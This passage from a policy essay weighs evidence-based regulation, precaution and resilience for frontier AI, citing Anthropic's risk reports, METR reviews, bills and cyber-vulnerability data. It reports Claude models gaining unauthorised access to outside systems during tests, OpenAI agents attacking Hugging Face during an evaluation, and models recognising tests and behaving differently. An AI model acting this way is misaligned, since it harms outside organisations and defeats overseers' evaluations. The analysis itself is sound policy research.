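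The EU's AI Act requires more. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test their models, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. They must reduce the risks they find as well as describe them, so the Act goes some way beyond process regulation. Much of the resulting evidence goes to the Commission's AI Office rather than to the public, so outside researchers can't use it to catch the regulator's mistakes.

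### What disclosure has delivered

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discloses much more than SB 53 requires, so its record is a fairly favorable test of this view. In August 2026 it published a 186-page risk report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters that it had previously missed.

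METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In terms of the example above, they could not tell whether Anthropic's tests were closer to the 90% kind or the 60% kind.

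The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the published report would have been too reassured. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing.

An earlier review had a similar outcome. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the survey too small and too vaguely worded to show much. It still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests.

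By autumn METR had much better access. From August to October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff, so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public risk report said AI was accelerating this work "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic conceded that the factor might plausibly exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

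The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is respectable on both safety and commercial grounds, but the redactions leave readers with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence for them.

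In the most encouraging case, Anthropic found evidence it did not know it had while preparing to share records with an outsider. In July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

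These episodes support outside access much more strongly than they support published reports. They also suggest a remedy that Casper and colleagues had already proposed, in which developers would give unredacted documents to the authorities and redacted ones to the public. Officials then wouldn't have to trust the company's choice of what to redact.

However, if a law enforces whatever companies choose to promise, companies will promise less unless the law also sets a minimum. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a cautious lawyer will recommend publishing a modest one. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and contains nothing binding on the models it uses internally. Dario Amodei, the chief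 executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, and both men may be right.

### Burden and the slide towards heavier rules

Critics say that 15 sets of duties would create too much paperwork for developers. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is far less burdensome than a restriction on what a company may sell, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding duties, such as risk assessments and staged releases. This reply is convincing for those companies but not for small developers that have made no such commitments, which is why SB 53's revenue threshold is sensible. For large companies, the more serious burden may be the loss of secrets, as Anthropic's redactions suggest, and a revenue threshold doesn't protect them from that.

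Opponents also expect reporting rules to lead to heavier ones. An agency that collects incident reports will have staff, a budget and a growing list of alarming events, and somebody will propose that it do more. Casper and colleagues accept that regulation does expand this way. But they point out that people would have to decide on each further step, and that if the evidence persuaded them, the rules would have served their purpose. They argue that it would be odd to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses.

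That is a good answer if the information is balanced, but incident reports record failures and leave out the tasks that went well. "Four break-ins" sounds worse than "four break-ins found among 481 million transcripts", although the second figure misleads too, because most of those transcripts came from work in which a break-in was never likely. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which an agent could have reached the internet and had some reason to attack. A reporting law should require that number along with the incidents. Without it, legislators may well move towards heavier rules for bad reasons.

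### Tests that change what they measure

A deeper difficulty, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), is that people who know how they will be judged work towards the measure and may neglect what it was supposed to track. Schools teach to the test, and Volkswagen wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made its cars run more cleanly during them. An AI developer could do the same on purpose, but Gasser and colleagues stress that models can learn to recognise a test and behave differently without anyone instructing them to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

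The authors overstate how fast models adapt when they write that a model's performance evolves immediately in response to evaluation. Taking a test does not normally retrain a model. Models usually adapt later, when developers train the next version with the known tests in mind, or when test questions leak into the training data, as happened with GPT-4. That leaves a regulator some time to change the tests, though perhaps not much.

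Testing can leave the government worse off than not testing if the test becomes less accurate and the government doesn't notice. Suppose models learn to pass the earlier test, so that it detects only 40% of high-risk cases, while the government still believes it detects 90%. The government drops the strict rule whenever the test finds no high risk, misses a high risk 12% of the time, and faces an expected loss of 13.6. Without the test, it would have kept the strict rule and faced an expected loss of 10.

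Gasser and colleagues want governments to keep measuring, but with several measures that are hard to satisfy all at once and evaluators who have different incentives. They also want every evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still works. A body whose main job is to test the tests would watch for warning signs, such as every model suddenly scoring near the top, or scores improving while real-world results do not. Incident reports and monitoring after release become more valuable under this approach because they show when a test has stopped tracking real-world results. But Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was still much less developed than testing before it.

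Their proposal is expensive, and they admit that no existing institution can carry it out. But the alternative is to rely on tests whose accuracy is unknown and probably declining, which looks like a bad option when you work through the numbers.

### Evidence about risks and evidence about rules

Nearly everything on the list of 15 would help a government learn about AI's dangers, but very little would help it learn whether a particular law reduces them. If, in the same example, the strict rule has a 50% chance of preventing all the harm and a 50% chance of preventing none, its expected cost is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, the same as having no rule. Finding out whether the rule works would lower the expected cost to 15, because the government would keep a working rule at a cost of 10 and drop a useless one, leaving the original 20. That knowledge, which no risk assessment provides, is worth 5, nearly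 as much as the good test in the original example.

Incident counts can mislead because a reporting rule changes the count. After OpenAI adopted a new disclosure policy, its list of published incidents grew quickly, though most of the incidents had happened months earlier. If a strict safety law had taken effect on the same day, a naive comparison would have shown incidents rising sharply under the law.

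Reporting therefore has to start well before the rule it will help evaluate. A year or two of consistent reports would give a regulator a baseline for checking whether serious incidents per million agent tasks fell after a substantive rule began. Other causes could still explain a fall, since models and safeguards change every few months. A regulator could get better evidence by choosing at random which models to inspect intensively and comparing their outcomes with those of the other models, though with a handful of developers this might take years to show anything. Researchers have already measured compliance with some AI rules, but even full compliance doesn't show that a rule makes anyone safer.

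### Approval before release as a source of evidence

Advocates of evidence-producing rules should like the half of the MONITOR Act that requires companies to get permission to sell a model, because it gives them a strong reason to grant independent evaluators access. This requirement gives a government more leverage than any reporting law over a developer that doesn't want to answer questions.

Their concern is with the government's power to refuse approval, partly because that power would make the evidence worse. When a failed test can keep a product worth billions off the market, the developer gains far more by learning to pass it and loses far more by volunteering a worrying result. A refusal also leaves nothing to compare the test result with, since nobody would find out whether the blocked model would have done harm in public use.

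On this view, Congress should begin with rules closer to the reporting duties of the original FRONTIER Act and add the outside access that proved useful at Anthropic. The rules should also cover models in internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents arose. Congress could add an approval process once evaluators had shown how often their tests miss a dangerous model, for instance through trials with planted abilities. If the tests miss four in ten, approval would be hard to justify, because officials would be licensing models based on a test that should not change their minds.

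## The case for acting before the evidence

Supporters of precaution think a government should act on a credible possibility of grave harm before it has proof. If a test misses four in ten dangerous models, they would keep the tested models off the market, because nobody can tell which ones are safe. Where the harm would be irreversible, they want developers to show that a system is safe.

The best argument for acting early is that some harms leave no chance to learn from them. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next design. That method works only if people survive and can try again. If AI systems permanently took control from humans, or helped someone release a pathogen that killed most people, nobody could use what the event had shown about the danger. So a government that waits to see this kind of harm before acting will always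 act too late.

The burden of proof matters because it affects whether developers investigate the safety of their models, which they can do more cheaply than anyone else. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits when nobody investigates, whereas a developer that has to prove its model is safe loses sales until it does so.

### Weak, strong and ruin-based precaution

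The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of proof should not delay protection against grave harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sorts its wordings from weak to strong. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version still takes costs into account and does not oblige governments to act.

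The Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued at a meeting in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponents. Sunstein points out that its effect then depends on what they have to prove. The strictest version he lists, from the law professor Richard Stewart, would prohibit any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its proponents show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

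In 2025, companies released models without being able to rule out that the models could help people make biological weapons. The weak version would have let a government require extra safeguards without waiting for an attack, while Stewart's strictest version would have blocked their release.

Taleb, Read and colleagues propose a third version in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). It is stricter still but applies only to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and permits no recovery, such as human extinction. Ruin rules out any later gains, just as a gambler who has lost everything can't play the next round, however good its odds.

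They give two reasons for treating ruin differently. Small risks add up when repeated, so someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined. And because extinction is permanent, they count its harm as infinite, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. They therefore reject cost-benefit analysis for such risks and hold that the only acceptable course is to avoid actions that could end in ruin. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms, and apply it to small-scale nuclear power, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

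The distinction between ruin and ordinary harm is sound, but both reasons prove less than claimed. Repeated risks lead to near-certain ruin only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If safety research halved the risk at every attempt, starting from 1%, the total over all future attempts would be about 2%. Treating ruin as an infinite loss is a bigger problem. If a law halved the yearly risk of extinction, the expected loss would still be infinite, so the argument provides no reason to pass the law. It also provides no reason to prefer a world without advanced AI to a world with it, because without AI humanity might die of a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

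Under a milder rule called maximin, a government chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recommends the rule for AI because nobody can yet quantify the catastrophic risks. The rule works when one policy removes the worst outcome. But an approval requirement only makes that outcome less likely, so its supporters still need at least rough probabilities.

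### A ban, a pause and a moratorium

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to ruin-based precaution. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, and it has not become law. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office described a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a separate, temporary pause in the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that support for the bill was uncertain.

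*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines the banned systems as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

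The pause is more defensible than the ban because it can end, though a slow or underfunded agency could keep it going for years. No demonstration of safety would lift the ban. The ban's first definition of superintelligence is also too broad for its purpose, because a system only has to match humans to meet it, and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale do. The second definition fits the argument from finality much better, but a regulator would need tests that reveal the ability it describes, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

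An earlier draft bill by Sanders (2026), the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted safeguards. It also makes stopping the default, but it would delay computing for all uses, including harmless ones.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues against waiting for clearer signs of danger before pausing. Nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, it argues, so limits have to start well below the danger point. The proposal would restrict some research as well as computing power, because the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed cap on computation would after five years allow models that would need 243 times as much computation today. The paper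 concedes that even a five-year pause might be too short.

### The value of keeping options open

Precaution can be justified even when the possible harm is finite. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as flooding a valley for a dam. They showed that if better information will arrive later, comparing only the costs and benefits expected today makes the irreversible choice look better than it is. Leaving the valley dry preserves the chance to use the new information. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and it exists even for people who are indifferent to risk.

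Publishing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, is a good example from AI because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 4 this year. From next year, it brings a benefit of 30 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. The probability that it is safe is 80%, and researchers will know within a year whether it is.

- publish now: 4 + 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 8
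- wait, then publish only if the model is safe: 0.8 × 30 = 24
- publish now, if recall were possible: 4 + 0.8 × 30 = 28

Publishing now is worth 8 and never publishing is worth 0, so someone who compared only those two options would publish now. Waiting is worth three times as much as publishing now. If the developer could recall the model, publishing now would be better than waiting.

The same result also supports those who want strong evidence before Congress passes a law it would struggle to repeal. Option value favours whichever step is easier to undo, so the two camps disagree partly about whether laws or AI systems are harder to reverse. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments handle the evidence dilemma by starting now to build the capacity to govern AI. Trained inspectors and legal powers held in reserve are easier to abandon than a ban.

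### Adopting a technology while learning about its dangers

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

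A planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector switch when

yearly gain > chance of disaster that year × chance that the sector is stuck × lasting loss if it is stuck

In the paper's example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The safest sectors adopt the technology first, and the rest follow at an increasing pace until adoption is complete after about 40 years.

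That assumes the new technology improves by 2.6% a year. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, a few years of delay reduce the total value of the future only slightly. This holds only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement justifies more adoption.

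The long delays depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain nothing at first. If it started 50% better, the paper's formula implies that about 12% of sectors would switch at once and all of them within about 29 years at the slower growth rate. In the model, society also learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. This looks doubtful for frontier AI, since many of the incidents of 2026 came to light because agents were running. If learning requires use, a planner would want early trials in a few sectors, a possibility the paper leaves for later research.

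Even with its original numbers, the model supports slow adoption more than a ban, because every sector eventually adopts the technology if no disaster occurs. In the model, companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, which gives governments a reason to intervene. A government could tax use of the technology, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until experience in other sectors was reassuring.

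### How much risk is growth worth?

The economy in that model survives its disaster. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he says he made up for illustration. Society should continue until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

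Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side starts at roughly 6. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

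**With γ = 1**, the left side equals 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4, or when consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

**With γ = 2**, it equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7. At that point, after 4.5 years, consumption has risen by 57% and the chance of extinction is about 4%.

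For the same technology, the acceptable chance of extinction is thus either one in three or one in twenty-five, depending on how much people would enjoy being very rich. If the yearly risk were 2%, the right side would be 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble, taken when society adopts the AI. It gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

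| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a lot, because the value of extra consumption falls much faster than the value of extra years. The case for accepting risk therefore depends more on whether advanced AI would greatly reduce deaths from disease than on how rich it would make everyone.

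These limits apply to a choice between going ahead now and never going ahead. Jones notes that safety research might lower the risk and that waiting for it could be the best policy, which is most of what moderate supporters of precaution ask for. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so their limits would be lower.

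*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a much lower figure, with a planner who accepts a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. That planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it is at the low end of expert estimates. A legislature can't determine where to set its limit from results that range from 0.28% to 93%. But the results do show that someone can accept a high risk without being reckless about the facts, by putting different values into the same kind of calculation.

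### The risks of precaution

Sunstein considers the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible. He objects that the strong version is "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or safety. A rule that keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe protects some patients and leaves others to die of the disease. Applied evenly, the strong principle would forbid both releasing the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss from a new technology more than a forgone benefit, and they tend to assume that nature is safer than it is.

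The overlooked risks in AI policy include delayed cures and rules that stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Some critics add that a pause could backfire by helping less careful developers catch up.

Supporters of precaution reply that humanity can recover from some losses, such as a cure arriving a year later than AI would have found it, but not from extinction. Sunstein partly accepted this reasoning in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), where he proposed that regulators pay to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm and take special precautions against catastrophic worst cases.

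The reply is right about humanity as a whole, but it overlooks permanent losses to individuals. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. A patient who dies during a year's delay cannot benefit from the cure that follows.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would cut deaths by 1%, a six-month delay would result in 300,000 more deaths. Suppose an approval law causes this delay and halves the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. If the risk is 1% a year without the law, the law saves about 374 million lives over ten years in expectation. If it is 0.01%, the law saves 4 million, still far more than the delay loses. But if AI would halve deaths, as in Jones's optimistic case, the delay loses 15 million lives, and the law saves more than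 that only at the higher risk. Someone who opposes precaution because delay would lose lives has to believe both that the risk is small and that the medical benefits are enormous and will come soon.

### What a delay costs, and when

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most forceful recent case against long delays. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises their average life expectancy unless the probability of catastrophe exceeds 97%. The threshold is so high because the model assumes that success would let people live for more than a thousand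 years. A 3% chance of 1,400 more years is worth 42 years on average, about what a typical person has left without superintelligence. His other models include factors that this one leaves out, such as the declining value of extra years.

The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the conclusion in *full speed ahead* and calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The surgery comparison does have a serious flaw, because a patient consents to an operation, whereas here a few companies would operate on eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. Bostrom's calculation also gives no weight to people not yet born, which removes the main reason to think extinction is worse than many separate deaths.

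For many cases, Bostrom prefers moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the value of each month of delay and favours an earlier pause. In its main scenario, a one-month pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by 0.117. That would raise a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 56%. If developers shifted their research computing to safety work during that month, the reduction would be 0.255.

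The value of each month of pause then falls, and after about 16 months of rapid AI progress a pause does more harm than good. By that point the existing AI model is dangerous, so a pause prolongs exposure to it, and less future risk remains for safety research to prevent. The paper allows that a later pause could be worth more if stronger AI models made safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. If the paper's model is right, supporters of a pause who plan to wait for an alarming incident may find that it comes too late for a pause to help.

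### Approval with the burden on the developer

Supporters of precaution should welcome the MONITOR Act's central rule, but they would closely examine what a developer has to show to win approval. A requirement to show no appreciable risk would work as a ban, given that METR could not confidently rule out misalignment even after reading Anthropic's internal report. A more moderate law would set a maximum acceptable risk and require the best available safeguards even when the risk is below that maximum.

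That maximum has to cover all approvals combined. If an agency approved 20 models a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, then after ten years it would have accepted an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe, even though each approval would have looked reasonable at the time.

Some dangers also arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Precaution therefore favours review before internal use, as in the SAFE AI Act, and perhaps before the largest training runs. Approval may be unnecessary for harms where a court could later order compensation. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance, but no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that worries supporters of precaution.

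Publishing a model's weights should face the strictest test, because officials have no chance to correct a mistaken approval once the weights are public. They have some chance if the model stays on its developer's servers, as the government showed in June 2026 when it got two Anthropic models withdrawn from public access.

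## The case for building resilience

An approval law can keep one company's model off the market, but it does little about a similar model that someone steals or trains abroad. Supporters of resilience would therefore protect the possible targets of such a model and prepare to recover from harm, whatever its source. A hospital that can restore its records within a day is better off whether an attacker uses a frontier model or guesses a password, so its managers don't have to predict which will happen.

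Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because businesses need time to build products around it and reorganise their work. But they intend much of their case for resilience to hold even if this forecast is wrong.

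### Why not plan for the likeliest danger?

Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that neither method works for AI catastrophes. Estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude, so a policy that depends on them will look arbitrary to anyone whose estimate is different.

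A policy that suits one worldview can also do damage if another is right. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on publishing model weights. If superintelligence is coming and is hard to control, it helps to have only a few developers to watch. But if AI is normal technology, the main dangers come from people and companies using it for their own ends, and nonproliferation gives a few companies more power. It also leaves much of the economy running on the same few models, so that one flaw affects all of it, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Open models, by contrast, spread power and help defenders, but if one turned out to be uncontrollable, nobody could withdraw it.

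Compromise doesn't remove this conflict, because a half-enforced licence could concentrate the market and still fail to contain a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would start with measures that help in either case.

The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, reaches a similar position without taking a view on how AI will develop. Régis and colleagues say the guide advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and stay able to adapt as they learn more.

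*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies the idea to rivalry between states. The two RAND researchers worry about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Governments that believe the first to reach AGI will permanently dominate the rest have a reason to take desperate risks. The researchers draw on the Cold War, when missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack gave both superpowers less reason to strike first. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They do not propose trying to win the race or restricting the pace of progress.

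### One cyberattack, from prevention to recovery

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write a convincing email to a hospital employee, steals the employee's password and tries to lock the hospital's files for ransom.

Prevention means keeping the criminal out. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. The hospital's suppliers also have to fix flaws in their software. According to Red Hat's *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings*, the software company assumes that researchers will keep finding flaws, perhaps faster, and organises how it receives and fixes them so that it can handle more from any source.

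Detection means noticing an attack in time to stop it. In May 2026 Google identified what it believed was the first zero-day exploit built with AI. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed. Criminals had planned to use this one on a mass scale, and Google stopped them before they began, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

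Containment limits what the criminal can reach after getting in. If the hospital divides its network and lets employees use only the systems they need, a password stolen from the billing office won't give access to the intensive care systems.

Recovery depends heavily on backups that the attacker can't reach. When the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped every copy of the company's central records of users and access rights except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office. With that copy, Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. A company with a proper offline backup wouldn't have to rely on a lucky power cut to preserve its records.

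Detection depends most on how AI develops, because software that watches for the habits of human attackers may miss an agent that works differently. The other three steps can go ahead without a forecast, although deciding how much to spend on them is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group faces 20 serious attempts a year. Prevention stops 90% of them, and staff detect half of the rest before they do damage. A successful attack disables 10 computer systems for five days:

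20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 × 5 = 50 system-days lost a year

If AI quadruples the number of attempts, the loss rises to 200 system-days a year. The group could bring it back down to 50 by halving both the number of systems that one attack can reach and the time needed to restore them. That work would help even if attempts never increased, cutting the loss from 50 to 12.5. It would save 37.5 system-days a year at the old rate of attack and 150 at the new one. If a lost system-day costs $10,000 and the work costs $1 million a year, it pays for itself only if attacks increase. A hospital can justify keeping backups without a forecast, but the case for expensive protection depends partly on one, as it does for any other policy.

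### Can defence keep up?

Like Kapoor's 2024 analysis of marginal risk, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience relies on defenders using AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In a 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that earlier automated tools could already find flaws on a scale no human could match, and that these tools became a standard part of defence even though anyone could download them. We can use data from 2026 to check whether defenders are fixing flaws as well as finding them.

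AI has become very good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and reports what it finds to the code's maintainers, who are often unpaid.

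By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Repairs were much slower. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

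The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog nearly tripled. At the average pace between those dates, about three fixes a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, is harsher and counts only 217 fixes. Just 15 of these were added in two months, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because VulnCheck used the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", whereas the higher figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has something to gain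 from the dispute.

The backlog includes false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than it looks, but maintainers still have to read every report.

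Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws found with AI. In the first half of 2026 they exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general, according to Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. But a low rate is less reassuring when the total is growing fast, and Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, covers an analysis by Cisco's security researchers, who found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year while additions to a US government list of flaws used in real attacks had risen 37%. On those figures the exploited share fell by about a third, but a hospital still had 37% more exploited flaws to deal with. Google estimates that exploitation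 grew more, by almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. If Google is right, attackers are nearly keeping pace with discovery.

Defenders also have less time to fix flaws. Poireault reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If one AI model can find a flaw, another probably can too. For that reason, from 2027 Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them (Zorz 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Unless repairs speed up, the new deadline will make more flaws public before they are fixed.

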